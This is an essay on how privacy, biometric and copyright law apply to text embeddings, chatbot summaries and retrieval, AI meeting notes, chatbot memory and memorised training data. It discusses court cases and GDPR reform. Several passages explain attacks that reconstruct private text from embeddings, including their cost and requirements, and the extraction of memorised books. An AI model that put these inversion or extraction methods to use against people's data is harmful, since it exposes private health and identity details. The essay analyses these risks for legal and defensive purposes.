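Whether a text can be recovered from its embedding depends mostly on its length. Morris and colleagues did not test texts longer than 128 tokens, and exact recovery was already rare at 81. The essay has about 1,200 tokens, so these experiments give no evidence that anyone could rebuild it from a single vector. Splitting it into four passages still leaves about 300 tokens in each. But some systems embed every sentence separately, and "Hannah Pryce had a stroke in March" is well within the range where the attack works. How an engineer splits documents for search can therefore determine how much a thief could read.

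Adding random noise to embeddings also makes the original text harder to reconstruct. When Morris and colleagues added a small amount to each vector, search quality fell by about 2%, while the score for reconstructed wording fell to 13% of its original level. However, they had trained their attack on vectors without noise, and an attacker who expected noise could train on noisy ones.

An attacker also usually needs to query the encoder, which is easy if the company used a public commercial service. All the attacks compared in *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) need either this access or leaked pairs of texts and vectors. The requirements are shrinking. One of the attacks, Zero2Text (2026), needs no leaked pairs or prior training because it has an ordinary language model propose sentences and checks them against the encoder.

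Even when the encoder is private, an attacker can sometimes recover information about the original text from its embeddings. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* that different encoders arrange texts in similar patterns. They trained a translator to convert vectors from an unknown encoder into those of a known one, without any examples of the same text encoded by both, and then applied an existing inversion method. For some pairs of encoders, the reconstructed text revealed information about up to 80% of the emails tested. The reconstructions were imperfect, and the attacker needs a large collection of vectors from the unknown encoder, which someone who steals a whole database would have.

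The proof by Nikolaou and colleagues that different texts produce different internal states has limited relevance to embeddings. Their reconstruction algorithm uses a separate state for every token, whereas an embedding compresses the whole text into one vector. Even if two texts have different vectors, there may be no practical way to recover either text from its vector.

### Face templates in Illinois

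A face template is also a vector, and it lies close to the vectors made from other photographs of the same person. Researchers have reconstructed recognisable faces from such vectors, but a company can identify someone just by comparing one template with another.

Illinois has regulated biometric data since 2008 through its Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA). A company must inform people in writing and obtain a written release before it collects a "biometric identifier", which includes a scan of face geometry. People can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The statute excludes photographs from its definition of biometric identifiers, and technology companies argued that this also excluded templates made from photographs.

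In *Rivera v. Google* (2017), someone else's Android phone had uploaded photographs of Lindabeth Rivera to Google Photos, which made a template of her face. Google argued that the law covered only scans of a person who was physically present. Edmond Chang, a federal judge in Chicago, disagreed. He held that a template made from a photograph can be a scan of face geometry, because the statute does not specify how a company must take its measurements. He noted that the law also covers information based on an identifier, which prevents companies from avoiding it by converting the identifier into another format.

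The judge ended the case in 2018 because the plaintiffs had not shown the concrete injury that federal courts require. The litigation continued in state court, and Google settled it for $100 million in 2022. The Ninth Circuit took a different view of injury in *Patel v. Facebook* (2019), holding that making a face template without consent invades a person's private affairs. Facebook settled that case for $650 million.

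Later rulings limited what counts as a template and who holds it:

- In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit considered the "face signatures" that Facebook computed for everyone in an uploaded photograph, including people without accounts. Facebook compared them with its users' templates and discarded them. The court held that BIPA did not cover the signatures of non-users, because on the evidence they could not identify anyone.
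- In *Martell v. X Corp.* (2024), a federal judge in Illinois dismissed a claim about PhotoDNA, which computes a code for a whole image to detect known abuse material. The plaintiff had not plausibly alleged that the software scanned faces.
- In *Barnett v. Apple* (2022), an Illinois appeals court held that Apple did not possess the face and fingerprint templates on its customers' devices, since the customers controlled them and Apple did not store them on its servers.

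*Zellmer* is hard to reconcile with the British *Bridges* litigation, in which the courts found that the police were processing the biometric data even of people who matched nobody on a watchlist. The results differ partly because the statutes do. The Ninth Circuit asked whether the face signature could identify the person, while the English courts also gave weight to singling out a face and comparing it.

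US law can sometimes cover these vectors without a biometric statute. In 2021 the FTC ordered the photo app company Everalbum to delete face embeddings it had made without users' consent.

### Biometric data under the GDPR

Article 4(14) of the GDPR defines biometric data as personal data that results from "specific technical processing" of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics and allows or confirms their unique identification. Article 9 gives this data the same special protection as health data when an organisation uses it to uniquely identify someone. According to recital 51, an ordinary photograph does not qualify unless someone processes it in this way. The EU and Illinois both regulate a template more strictly than the picture it came from because the template is a mathematical representation that can identify a person.

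The best-known recent case about templates concerns Worldcoin, now called World, a project that scans people's eyes to prove that each account belongs to a different person. Its device, the Orb, photographs the irises and converts their patterns into an *iris code*, a string of ones and zeros. When someone signs up, the system counts how many digits differ between their code and each stored one. A small enough difference means the person has registered before.

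World does not need names to use iris codes. The Bavarian data protection authority nevertheless applied the GDPR in its December 2024 decision. It ordered World to provide a proper erasure procedure, obtain explicit consent for certain steps and delete some data collected without a sufficient legal basis. These orders presuppose that an iris code can be personal data even without a name attached, which fits its function of telling one individual from all others.

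World had already changed its system in 2024, splitting the codes into shares held by separate organisations so that none could read a code alone. It appealed, and wanted the courts to decide whether this technique makes the data anonymous. The argument is relevant to embeddings too, because it depends on who can recombine the shares.

### Personal for one holder and not for another

The EU's test for whether data relates to an identifiable person comes from *Breyer* (2016). Patrick Breyer objected to German federal government websites recording visitors' internet addresses. The addresses changed between connections, and only the internet provider knew which customer had used one at a given time. The ECJ held that they could be personal data for the government if it had legal means of getting the provider's information, for example through the authorities after a cyberattack. A means of identification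 does not count if the law prohibits it or if it would take so much time, money and labour that the risk of identification is insignificant.

*EDPS v SRB*, decided in September 2025, applied the test to data passed from one organisation to another. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had asked shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular for comments. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which could not see the list linking codes to names. Several people complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) that the SRB had not told them it would share comments with Deloitte.

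The ECJ ruled that the comments were personal data for the SRB, which held the list, because personal opinions relate to the people who express them. It also ruled that the same coded comments were not necessarily personal data for Deloitte, if Deloitte had no realistic way of identifying who wrote them. But the SRB's duty to tell people who would receive their data depended on the SRB's own position when it collected the comments, so it had to mention Deloitte either way. White & Case (2026) describes this as a more subjective approach to identifiability than the one in *Breyer*, although both decisions look at the means a particular holder is reasonably likely to use.

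A company might store users' essays on its own servers, embed them sentence by sentence with OpenAI's encoder, and send the vectors and record numbers to a hosting vendor. The vectors are almost certainly personal data for the company, whether or not inversion works, because it can look up each record number and find the sentence about Hannah Pryce. If she makes a valid erasure request, the company should delete the vectors along with the text. It must also tell people that the vendor, or a vendor of that kind, receives their data.

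The vendor has no list, but an attack that reconstructs text from embeddings may be a realistic substitute. Any paying customer can use the encoder, and Vec2Text's code is public. Elaasar and Lopes needed about 62 hours on five graphics processors to train their attack on OpenAI's encoder, or roughly 308 processor-hours. At a rental price of one dollar per processor-hour, that would cost about $300, plus the fees for querying the encoder. The vendor could then reuse the attack on every embedded sentence it hosts. This is hardly disproportionate effort in the sense of *Breyer*, especially if the result is a full name and a diagnosis.

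The vendor has a stronger case if the company embeds long passages, adds noise or uses a private encoder. Forbidding inversion by contract also makes it less likely, but a contract is weaker than the legal prohibition mentioned in *Breyer*. If the company encrypts the vectors and keeps the key, the vendor probably cannot identify anyone, but ordinary similarity search will no longer work on the vectors.

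*EDPS v SRB* did not settle how the GDPR treats a vendor that stores data on a company's instructions but cannot identify anyone. The cautious course is to sign the contract the GDPR requires for such service providers. The answer could also change even if the vectors do not, because a better attack gives the vendor a new way to identify people.

### The proposed change to the definition

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would have amended Article 4(1) so that whether information is personal depends on who holds it. Information would not be personal for an organisation that could not identify the person by means it was reasonably likely to use, even if a later recipient could.

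The EU's data protection authorities objected to the amendment in a joint opinion. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, they said the definition should state what personal data is "instead of what it is not". They also opposed a separate proposal to let the Commission specify when pseudonymised data stops being personal. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) supported the amendment as a codification of *Breyer* and *EDPS v SRB*, and complained that guidance in a recital does not bind in the way an article does.

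Most member states sided with the authorities. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note from April, dropped both proposals and suggested a new Article 29a instead. This would put the "reasonably likely" test into the GDPR's articles. It would also have the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, issue an opinion on when pseudonymisation prevents identification. The Board might eventually address embeddings in such an opinion.

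The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a later draft from June, differs from the Commission's position on data that an organisation passes on. Its recital 27a says that seemingly impersonal data may become personal, for both the sender and the recipient, when it is made available to someone who can identify the people concerned. A vendor that cannot identify anyone from its vectors might therefore be handling personal data when it gives them to a contractor that can.

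The member states' final position, from October 2026, leaves the definition of personal data unchanged and, as White reports, adds standards for pseudonymisation. Negotiations with the European Parliament can begin only once Parliament has its own position. The privacy group noyb counted more than 1,000 proposed amendments on the GDPR and electronic privacy (*Ranking*, 2026). On 17 November, *Digitaler Omnibus*, a topic page on the German news site netzpolitik.org, still listed the GDPR changes as planned. For now, the definition the ECJ interpreted in *EDPS v SRB* remains in force.

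### Is an embedding a copy of the text?

No court in the EU, the UK or the United States is known to have decided whether a text embedding, stored without its source text, reproduces protected expression. The closest disputes are about model weights, and Hacker notes that courts in London and Munich have reached different results on those.

In the United States, the rightholder would rarely have trouble meeting the duration requirement, because a search index may keep a vector for years. It would be harder to show that anyone can perceive or reproduce the work from the vector. The evidence suggests that no one can do so from a single vector of the whole 900-word essay. If the index holds vectors of single sentences, however, the rightholder could demonstrate the attack in court, since section 101 allows the work to be perceived or reproduced with the aid of a machine.

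An embedding shows how close each guess at the original text is and in which direction to correct it, which is why Vec2Text can find one sentence among 10^143 possibilities. This weakens the developer's best reply, that the inversion model writes the text and the vector only confirms a correct guess. That reply better describes a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file, which can confirm a correct guess but gives no information about a near miss. Few people would call the hash of a novel a copy of it.

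The developer could also argue that embeddings record only meaning and that copyright does not protect ideas, but the experiments make this doubtful. Elaasar and Lopes had a language model paraphrase 800 instructions, then tried to reconstruct the paraphrases from their embeddings. With OpenAI's encoder, they recovered the exact wording of 19.8% of the paraphrases, compared with 24.5% of the originals. If the embeddings held only meaning, the attack should seldom have been able to distinguish one phrasing from another.

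EU law may be less favourable to developers, since it covers partial reproduction in any form. The extracts in *Infopaq* were eleven words long, or about 15 tokens, a length at which inversion works well. In the 2023 experiments, Vec2Text exactly recovered 66% of a set of questions that averaged 15.7 tokens. However, the ECJ held in *Pelham v Hütter* (2019) that a musician who samples a recording and alters the sample until listeners cannot recognise it has not reproduced the recording. That case concerned the rights of record producers, and nobody suggested that listeners could recover the original recording from the new track.

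Face templates are an easier case because they are designed to leave out the photographer's contributions, such as framing, lighting and timing. A template is personal data about the person in the picture but is very unlikely to be a copy of the photograph.

A company that computes embeddings of a text has to copy the text to do so, and it needs a licence or an exception for that copy even if the embeddings are not copies themselves. In the EU, the exception would often be the one for text and data mining. If the embeddings are not copies, the company can delete the texts after the mining, and copyright law does not limit how long it keeps the index of embeddings. If they are copies, the exception's time limit on keeping copies also applies to the index.

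## Summaries, retrieved answers and inferences

A summary can be read without an inversion attack, so a judge can compare a chatbot's 100-word summary directly with the original essay. In a copyright case, the judge looks at how much of the author's expression the summary keeps, because anyone may repeat the facts. In a privacy case, the wording hardly matters, and a sentence can be personal data even if the AI system was the first to write it.

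### US rulings on summaries

To prove infringement in the US, a copyright holder must show that the defendant copied the work and that the result is *substantially similar* to it. Courts normally consider whether an ordinary reader would overlook the differences and conclude that one text came from the other. If a work mixes protected expression with unprotected material such as facts, courts apply a "more discerning" test and compare only the protected parts.

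On 27 October 2025, Judge Sidney Stein, who handles the consolidated lawsuits against OpenAI in New York, rejected OpenAI's request to dismiss a group of authors' claim that ChatGPT's outputs infringed their copyrights. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Can't Nix Claims ChatGPT Outputs Infringe Copyrights* (2025), he relied on two outputs about books by George R.R. Martin, a detailed summary of *A Game of Thrones* and an outline for an alternative sequel to *A Clash of Kings*.

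The judge let the claim proceed. According to Loeb & Loeb's *In Re OpenAI Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025), he held that the authors had adequately alleged that OpenAI copied their text, and that a reasonable jury could find the outputs substantially similar to the books. Publishers Weekly's *Authors' class action lawsuit against OpenAI moves forward* quotes his view that the summary conveyed the novel's tone and feel "by parroting the plot, characters, and themes".

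A novelist invents the events as well as the sentences, so a summary of a novel can take protected expression without repeating any of its wording. In 1993 the Second Circuit held that a guidebook infringed copyright by retelling episodes of the television series *Twin Peaks* in detail. But in April 2025 Judge Stein dismissed the Center for Investigative Reporting's claim over ChatGPT's bullet-point summaries of its news articles, because the summaries differed too much from the originals in style, length and sentence structure.

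Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, objected that the October ruling could also make Wikipedia's plot summaries infringing. His worry is reasonable, but Judge Stein did not decide whether fair use would excuse ChatGPT's summaries, and an encyclopaedia might have a stronger fair use defence than a commercial chatbot.

Another judge in the same court considered news summaries on 13 November. In *Decision and Order Denying Defendant's Partial Motion to Dismiss*, McMahon (2025) let fourteen publishers, including Condé Nast, the Guardian and the Los Angeles Times, proceed with all their claims against Cohere, a Canadian AI company. Cohere's Command models can fetch web pages before answering, and an "Under the Hood" panel lets users open the full documents used for a reply. The publishers alleged that the panel displayed entire paywalled articles.

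Cohere asked the judge to dismiss the trademark claims and the claim that it was responsible for its users' copyright infringement. On the claim that Cohere itself had infringed copyright, it challenged only the theory that a "substitutive summary", which people can read in place of the article, infringes, and did not contest the allegations of word-for-word copying at this stage. It argued that Command's summaries put facts into new sentences. But the publishers had supplied 75 examples, and said 50 included verbatim copying and the rest mixed verbatim copying with close paraphrase. In response to "Tell me about the unknowability of the undecided voter", Command allegedly returned eight of the ten paragraphs of a New Yorker article with very minor changes.

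Cohere also argued that any copying was too small to matter. It relied on *Nihon Keizai Shimbun v. Comline* (1999), a Second Circuit case about English abstracts of Japanese business news, and read it as suggesting that copying about 20% of an article is generally not enough to infringe. McMahon replied that the Second Circuit had expressly refused to decide infringement by counting words, and she left the comparison to a jury.

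The Cohere ruling offers little guidance on true summaries because the judge's main example was closer to a copy of the article. If Command had reported the New Yorker's points in different words and a different order, the publishers' claim would have been much weaker. Both judges also had to assume the plaintiffs' factual allegations were true, as courts do at this stage.

In December 2025, Judge Stein dismissed some of the publisher Ziff Davis's claims in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* and allowed others to continue (Stein, 2025). Sookman, in *Ziff Davis v OpenAI*, reads the decision as confirming that claims over AI outputs can survive a motion to dismiss. Judge Stein also held that a crawler does not break the US law against circumventing technical protections by ignoring robots.txt, a file that website owners use to ask bots to stay away.

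### The singer, the lake and the dolphins

The first case about generative AI to reach the ECJ concerns an article on balatonkornyeke.hu, a free news site about Lake Balaton. The Hungarian publisher Like Company runs the site and earns money from its advertising. The article, published on 21 July 2023, reported that the singer Kozsó wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at the lake.

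Someone later asked Google's chatbot, then called Bard and now Gemini, for a Hungarian summary of the site's article about the plan. According to *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026), the chatbot replied that the dolphins would live in a special pool on the Tihany peninsula, 25 metres long, 15 metres wide and 5 metres deep, and that critics feared for the animals and the environment. None of this was in the article. The chatbot also gave the pool's volume as 1,000 cubic metres, although a pool with those dimensions would hold 1,875.

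Like Company sued Google Ireland, alleging that the chatbot had repeatedly used its articles without permission between June 2023 and May 2024. It relied on the *press publishers' right*, which Article 15 of Directive (EU) 2019/790 created, and not on copyright. For about two years, this right lets publishers control whether online services reproduce their publications or make them available. It does not cover "individual words or very short extracts". The UK left the EU before the deadline for introducing the right and never adopted it.

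The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Summary of the request for a preliminary ruling* (2025) sets out the two sides' arguments. Like Company said that an online service could freely use no more than an article's title, and that agreeing to appear in search results did not mean agreeing to chatbot summaries. Google replied that the chatbot's answer repeated only some facts from the article and that most of the answer was "hallucination", meaning the chatbot had made it up. It also argued that the exceptions for temporary copies and for text and data mining would cover any copying.

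The Budapest Regional Court sent the ECJ four questions, two about training and two about the chatbot's answers.

### How a chatbot fetches and copies an article

Gemini uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) to help answer questions about current events. In a typical system, software turns the user's question into a search query, such as "Kozsó dolphins Balaton", and a search engine returns a list of matching pages. The system then obtains the text of the best matches, either by visiting the websites or by reading copies that the search engine's crawler made earlier. It removes menus and advertisements, selects the most relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. The model writes its reply from the question and these passages.

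This process can leave several copies of the article. The crawler's copy may last for weeks or longer. The extracted text and the key-value cache that the model computes from it may disappear within seconds or minutes. The reply stays in the user's chat history, and a log may hold both the reply and the passages it was based on. All of this can happen even if the article was never in the model's training data.

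The distinction between retrieval and training complicated the Hungarian case. The Budapest court describes Gemini as a model that is "neither an information database, nor an information retrieval system", but adds that it uses the Google Search database to collect data. Although a model is not a database, a chatbot that combines a model with a search engine can deliver what a database contains.

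### The Advocate General's test

Advocate General Maciej Szpunar published his opinion on 3 November 2026 (Szpunar, 2026, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*). An Advocate General is an independent adviser who proposes an answer before the ECJ's judges decide. Szpunar concentrates on the chatbot's answers and treats retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) as an online use of a press publication. He considers the training questions hypothetical and addresses them only for completeness.

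Szpunar considers the copies made during retrieval separately from the answer. He thinks RAG may involve *technical reproductions* of an article, which need the publisher's permission in some circumstances but not in others. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the opinion, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), gives two factors that decide whether the use falls within the publisher's reproduction right.

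The first is access to an article, which is unlawful if, for example, the chatbot bypasses a paywall or another effective technical measure that restricts access or scraping. Rijo reads this as an infringement in itself, so a provider that bypassed a paywall could be liable even if its answer contained only facts.

The second factor is expression. An answer that only reports facts from the article does not infringe copyright, but it does if it reuses the article's expression so recognisably that the user no longer needs to read the original. A paraphrase can still infringe if it follows the original closely.

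Suppose the article had begun, "Every summer Kozsó brings the same dream to the shore, and every summer the lake sends it home." A chatbot could safely answer that the singer has wanted to keep dolphins at Balaton for more than 20 years. It would run a greater risk by answering, "Each year Kozsó carries his old dream down to the water, and each year Balaton turns it away." The second answer shares few words with the original but reproduces the writer's image and the rhythm of the sentence. One such sentence would not replace a whole article, so an answer would have to continue in this way to infringe.

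A reader may also be satisfied with the bare facts and never visit the publisher's website. That is not infringement under Szpunar's test, because the substitution must result from copied expression. The test therefore addresses only part of the publishers' complaint. Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026) describes online media losing traffic as chatbot summaries replace search results that contain links, and many of those summaries may contain only facts.

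The publisher's other right, over making articles available to the public, is harder to infringe. A chatbot normally infringes it only if its answers systematically contain recognisable expression from the article, so a single reply would not usually be enough. The provider is responsible for such uses if they are inherent in its business model or if it has not taken credible and effective measures against them. Szpunar also rejected Google's argument that publishers who put articles online without a paywall implicitly license chatbots to reuse them.

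The Budapest court asked whether it matters that a chatbot merely predicts the next word. Hong reports in Courthouse News that Google's lawyer told the hearing the model "constructs text probabilistically", but accepted that reproduction of existing text cannot be completely ruled out. The Advocate General's test leaves little room for a defence based on prediction, because it compares the answer with the article, regardless of how the model produced the words.

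Like Company may still lose. According to Rijo, Szpunar thought that the dolphin summary did not appear to meet the test. It helped Google that the chatbot had invented a pool, since that detail cannot have come from the article. TechnoLlama's *First case on AI and copyright referred to the CJEU* describes a later trial of the same prompt, in which Gemini's 235-word answer did not seem to directly reproduce text from the article, which was apparently 579 words long.

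The opinion does not bind the judges, although the ECJ often follows its Advocates General (Cornelißen 2026, *EuGH-Gutachten*). Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* lists the case as under deliberation. Once the ECJ has interpreted the law, the Budapest court will have to apply it to the chatbot's output about Kozsó's dolphins.

### Objections and warnings

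Scholars had warned before the opinion that the case was poorly suited to settling the law on AI. Mezei, Kretschmer and colleagues (March 2026) presented the views of an independent association of European copyright academics in *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*. They complained that the Budapest court had blurred the differences between a chatbot, a language model and a search engine. The court had also, they said, confused the press publishers' right with authors' copyright, and questions about training with questions about a chatbot's output.

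Szpunar dealt with much of this by separating training from retrieval and confining his main analysis to the press right. The European Copyright Society also had a broader concern that better definitions cannot resolve. It feared a rash decision would push Europe towards a "licensing economy" in which non-European multinationals supply AI as a service, without ensuring that creators consent or receive a fair share of the revenue. Leaving facts free to use reduces that risk, because a small developer would not need a licence for every factual answer.

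*Preserving balance in the EU digital single market* (Bonadio and Guadamuz, 2026), an article funded by Google, takes a position closer to Google's. It argues that a RAG summary falls outside the press right if it paraphrases the article and stays within "very short extracts". Szpunar does not treat chatbot summaries as clearly free to use on that basis, but both views would probably lead to the same result for a two-sentence answer that reports only facts.

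Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, criticizes the opinion's economics. He counts 34 premises about the market, 18 of them without a source, and says no competition authority has confirmed the central one, that publishers can bargain. Bargaining power matters because an exclusive right is worth little to a publisher that is in no position to refuse.

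Szpunar returned to the subject on 19 November in *Streamz*, a case about a Belgian law on payments to publishers and artists. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (2026) reports his view that when an online service reuses an article the publisher has already put online, it performs a separate act that falls within the publisher's exclusive right. A country may supervise negotiations over payment, but the publisher must remain free to refuse the use or allow it for free. Neither opinion would help a publisher that gets most of its readers from Google and fears losing them.

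### When an opinion about someone is personal data

False statements about an identifiable person are personal data too, so hallucination would not help Google in a privacy case. The invented pool was not in Like Company's article, but the reply still made a claim about Kozsó. The GDPR requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and gives people a right to have it corrected.

AI systems also produce opinions and assessments, which are harder to call true or false. In *YS and Others* (2014), applicants for residence permits in the Netherlands wanted to see the internal notes on their cases, called minutes. In each minute, an official recorded facts such as the applicant's name, nationality and religion, then analysed how the law applied to them.

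The ECJ held that the facts about the applicants, including those repeated in the legal analysis, were personal data, but the analysis itself was not. Data protection law lets people check whether data about them is accurate and whether an organisation is using it lawfully. In the ECJ's view, giving applicants the legal reasoning would not serve that purpose and would turn the right of access into a right to see administrative documents.

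*Nowak* (2017) took a much broader approach. Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, failed an open-book exam and asked for his script. The ECJ ruled that his answers were personal data because they reflected his knowledge and thinking. The examiner's comments were also Nowak's personal data, since they expressed an opinion about his performance and could affect him. They were the examiner's personal data as well.

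The ECJ held in *Nowak* that personal data includes opinions and assessments, and that information relates to a person if it is linked to them by its "content, purpose or effect". The ruling does not let an exam candidate use the right of correction to change wrong answers after the exam, but a candidate could use it if the examiners had confused their script with someone else's.

*YS* and *Nowak* are consistent if *YS* covers only reasoning about what the law means and how it applies. Suppose a chatbot reads Hannah Pryce's employment file and writes, "An employer must make reasonable adjustments for a disabled worker." That sentence is about the law, whereas "Pryce is unlikely to cope with full-time work" is an assessment of her, so *Nowak* applies even though a chatbot wrote it. The ECJ confirmed in a 2023 case about the credit agency CRIF that the right of access extends to information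 an organisation generates by processing someone's data, such as an assessment of their ability to pay.

### Sensitive facts and profiles

An AI system can also infer something that the original text never stated. In case C-184/20 (2022), the ECJ considered a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required heads of publicly funded organisations to declare their private interests online. The declarations included the name of a spouse or partner. A name is ordinary personal data, but a reader could often infer from it whether the person making the declaration was gay or straight.

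The ECJ held that publishing the names counted as processing sensitive data, because readers could learn someone's sexual orientation by comparison or deduction. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024) it used similar reasoning to hold that online orders for pharmacy-only medicines were data concerning health, even though the customer might have been buying for someone else.

These decisions make it difficult to avoid the GDPR's special rules by leaving out a diagnosis. If the essay had said only that Pryce spent the spring relearning how to hold a fork and find words, a chatbot might have noted "probable stroke". That note would be health data, and the original description probably would be too under the ECJ's reasoning. The provider could not avoid those rules by showing that the guess was wrong.

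California has a more specific rule for inferences. The California Consumer Privacy Act lets residents find out what personal information larger businesses hold about them, and it counts some inferences as personal information. In Opinion 20-303, issued in March 2022, the state's Attorney General concluded that these include inferences a business has generated itself, if they meet two conditions. The business must have drawn the inference from one of the types of information listed in the statute, and must use it to create a profile of the consumer, for example of their preferences, behaviour or abilities.

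It makes no difference whether the business started from public records. The second condition excludes some inferences, such as a full nine-digit postcode that a company works out to deliver a parcel and then discards. A business may keep its algorithm secret, but it has to disclose the result unless it can show that the result is itself a trade secret. Courts give such opinions considerable weight but do not have to follow them.

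The right to delete is narrower because it covers only information that the business collected "from" the consumer. A company could therefore argue that it must show Californians its inferences about them but need not delete those inferences.

### AI meeting notes

Meeting software now produces many such statements about people who never asked for them. Suppose that Pryce's employer uses an AI notetaker in a staff meeting that she does not attend. The system records the discussion, transcribes it and writes one page of notes:

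- The team will move to the new office on 3 May.
- Tom will rewrite the budget by Friday.
- Pryce will miss Thursdays until June for speech therapy.
- Dana seemed unconvinced by the plan.

The first line is not about anyone in particular. The second is ordinary personal data about Tom. The third is health data about Pryce, and C-184/20 would support the same conclusion if the notes mentioned only "her Thursday appointments at the stroke clinic". The last line is an assessment of Dana, which is personal data under *Nowak* whether a manager or a machine formed the opinion. The link to Dana is even clearer if the employer uses that line in a performance review.

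Copyright will rarely be the main problem, because the notes report decisions and facts. It could matter if someone read a chapter of an unpublished novel aloud and the transcript kept it word for word.

Deleting a meeting recording does not delete the notes made from it. Google Meet, for instance, saves its automatic notes as a separate document in the organiser's Drive, where colleagues can copy and forward them. In Microsoft Teams, organisers can choose to use the Copilot assistant only during the meeting, without saving a transcript. The employer then keeps much less, but the GDPR still covers the processing during the meeting, and participants can paste Copilot's answers into another file.

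### What a chatbot remembers after the chat is gone

Chatbot "memory" can store a fact separately from the conversation in which the user mentioned it. The original version of ChatGPT's memory writes short notes about the user and adds relevant ones to later prompts, so the model can use them without any change to its weights. After reading the essay, it might save, "User's close friend Hannah Pryce had a stroke and has recovered."

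When OpenAI launched ChatGPT's memory feature in February 2024, it warned users that deleting a chat does not erase the memories taken from it. Deleting only the memory may not remove a fact either, because since April 2025 ChatGPT has also been able to draw on past chats directly. To remove the fact, the user has to delete both the chat and the memory. According to OpenAI's 2025 help page, the company may still keep a log of deleted memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging.

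In 2025, Anthropic chose a different design for Claude, which summarizes the user's past chats and updates the summary about once a day. A fact from a deleted chat should therefore disappear from the summary at the next update. The user can also read and edit the summary. Both companies offer a temporary or incognito mode that does not add to memory.

The saved sentence about Pryce, like a one-line paraphrase in a summary, is health data but not a copy of the essay. A memory could be a copy if it kept a distinctive passage, for instance if the user asked the chatbot to remember the essay's closing poem word for word.

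The user may remember a friend's illness or write about it in a diary, since the GDPR does not apply to purely personal activities. That exemption does not cover a company that provides the means for such activities, so the AI provider needs its own legal ground for storing a memory of the illness.

Pryce has a right to see the memory and to correct it if it is wrong, for example if the system noted epilepsy instead of a stroke, but she is unlikely to know that it exists. She would have to ask the provider to search other people's accounts for her name, and the provider would have to protect those users' privacy when it answered. The user can find and delete the sentence in the settings in a few seconds, but may assume that it disappeared with the chat.

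## How much of the training data can be recovered from model weights

If a developer trains a model on the essay about Hannah Pryce, nobody can look up the essay in the weights the way the user can look up a saved memory. Researchers infer what the weights contain from the model's behaviour, usually by giving the model the beginning of a text and checking whether it produces the rest. These tests suggest that large models memorise only a small share of their training data, but that share can include whole books.

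### How training leaves a trace

Each training step makes the correct next token slightly more likely. The push towards that token is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave it, so worse predictions lead to larger pushes. If a model gives "Pryce" a probability of 0.001 after "my friend Hannah" and "of" a probability of 0.99 after "in the middle", the push is 0.999 for "Pryce" and 0.01 for "of".

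When a model trains on a text only once, later training usually undoes most of the resulting change to its weights. If the text mentions "my friend Hannah Pryce", other texts about friends called Hannah make different surnames more likely and "Pryce" less likely. The model retains the pattern these texts share, for example that a surname often follows "my friend Hannah". Most texts therefore make the model only slightly better at predicting English, and nobody can recover their wording.

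Models are more likely to memorise duplicated texts. If thousands of websites carry the same paragraph, training pushes the weights in the same direction thousands of times, until the model predicts each word with near certainty. Distinctive wording also matters. General patterns are enough to predict an ordinary sentence, but a model can predict an unusual name or image only if its weights encode something about the particular text. Famous speeches and popular novels are likely candidates for memorisation because they are both distinctive and widely copied. Even so, researchers don't fully understand why a model memorises one text and not another.

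The same text also leaves a weaker trace in a model when the rest of the training set is larger, an effect called *dilution*. *Hubble* (2025) demonstrated this by training models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens, with test passages inserted into the data for half of the models. An essay that appears once among trillions of tokens is heavily diluted.

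*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites earlier estimates that language models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of the sequences in their training data. The range is wide partly because models differ and partly because researchers have not agreed on what counts as memorisation.

### Memorisation, extraction and resemblance

Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, distinguishes memorisation from extraction, terms that people often use interchangeably. Memorisation is a property of the weights, whereas extraction happens when the model reproduces a memorised text in its output. A model may have memorised texts that no known prompt can extract, so a failed extraction attempt doesn't prove that a text is absent from the weights.

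An output can also resemble a training text because the words are so predictable that any good model would write them, or because the prompt supplied them. A chatbot that receives "Repeat after me" and the first line of a novel will return the line whether or not the novel was in its training data.

Researchers usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words, to rule out coincidence. Each additional word multiplies the ways the sentence could have continued, so the chance of an accidental match falls quickly with length.

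The minimum length of a counted match can greatly change the result. A 2026 study called *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* reported that specially adapted models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. It counted every run of five or more words that matched the book anywhere, and pooled the matches from 100 attempts at each excerpt. The prompts also contained detailed summaries of the excerpts. Cooper argues that a capable model could produce many of these short matches by chance or by rearranging words from the summary. The study reported coverage of 20% to 51% in 24 of its 243 results, although no single output in those cases matched its excerpt for more than 20 words.

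The study did not run its test on books published after the models' training, which would have shown how many matches arise without memorisation. It did obtain some long matches, including one of around 460 words, and Cooper accepts those as real extraction. Cooper also notes that other researchers have extracted large amounts of copyrighted text from commercial chatbots.

### The probability that a passage comes out

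A language model normally picks each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a memorised passage on one try and something else on the next. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a model gives each token in a 50-token passage a probability of 90%, it produces the complete passage only about 0.5% of the time (0.9^50 ≈ 0.005).

If a model produces a given 50-token continuation with probability p, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent tries is:

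1 − (1 − p)^n

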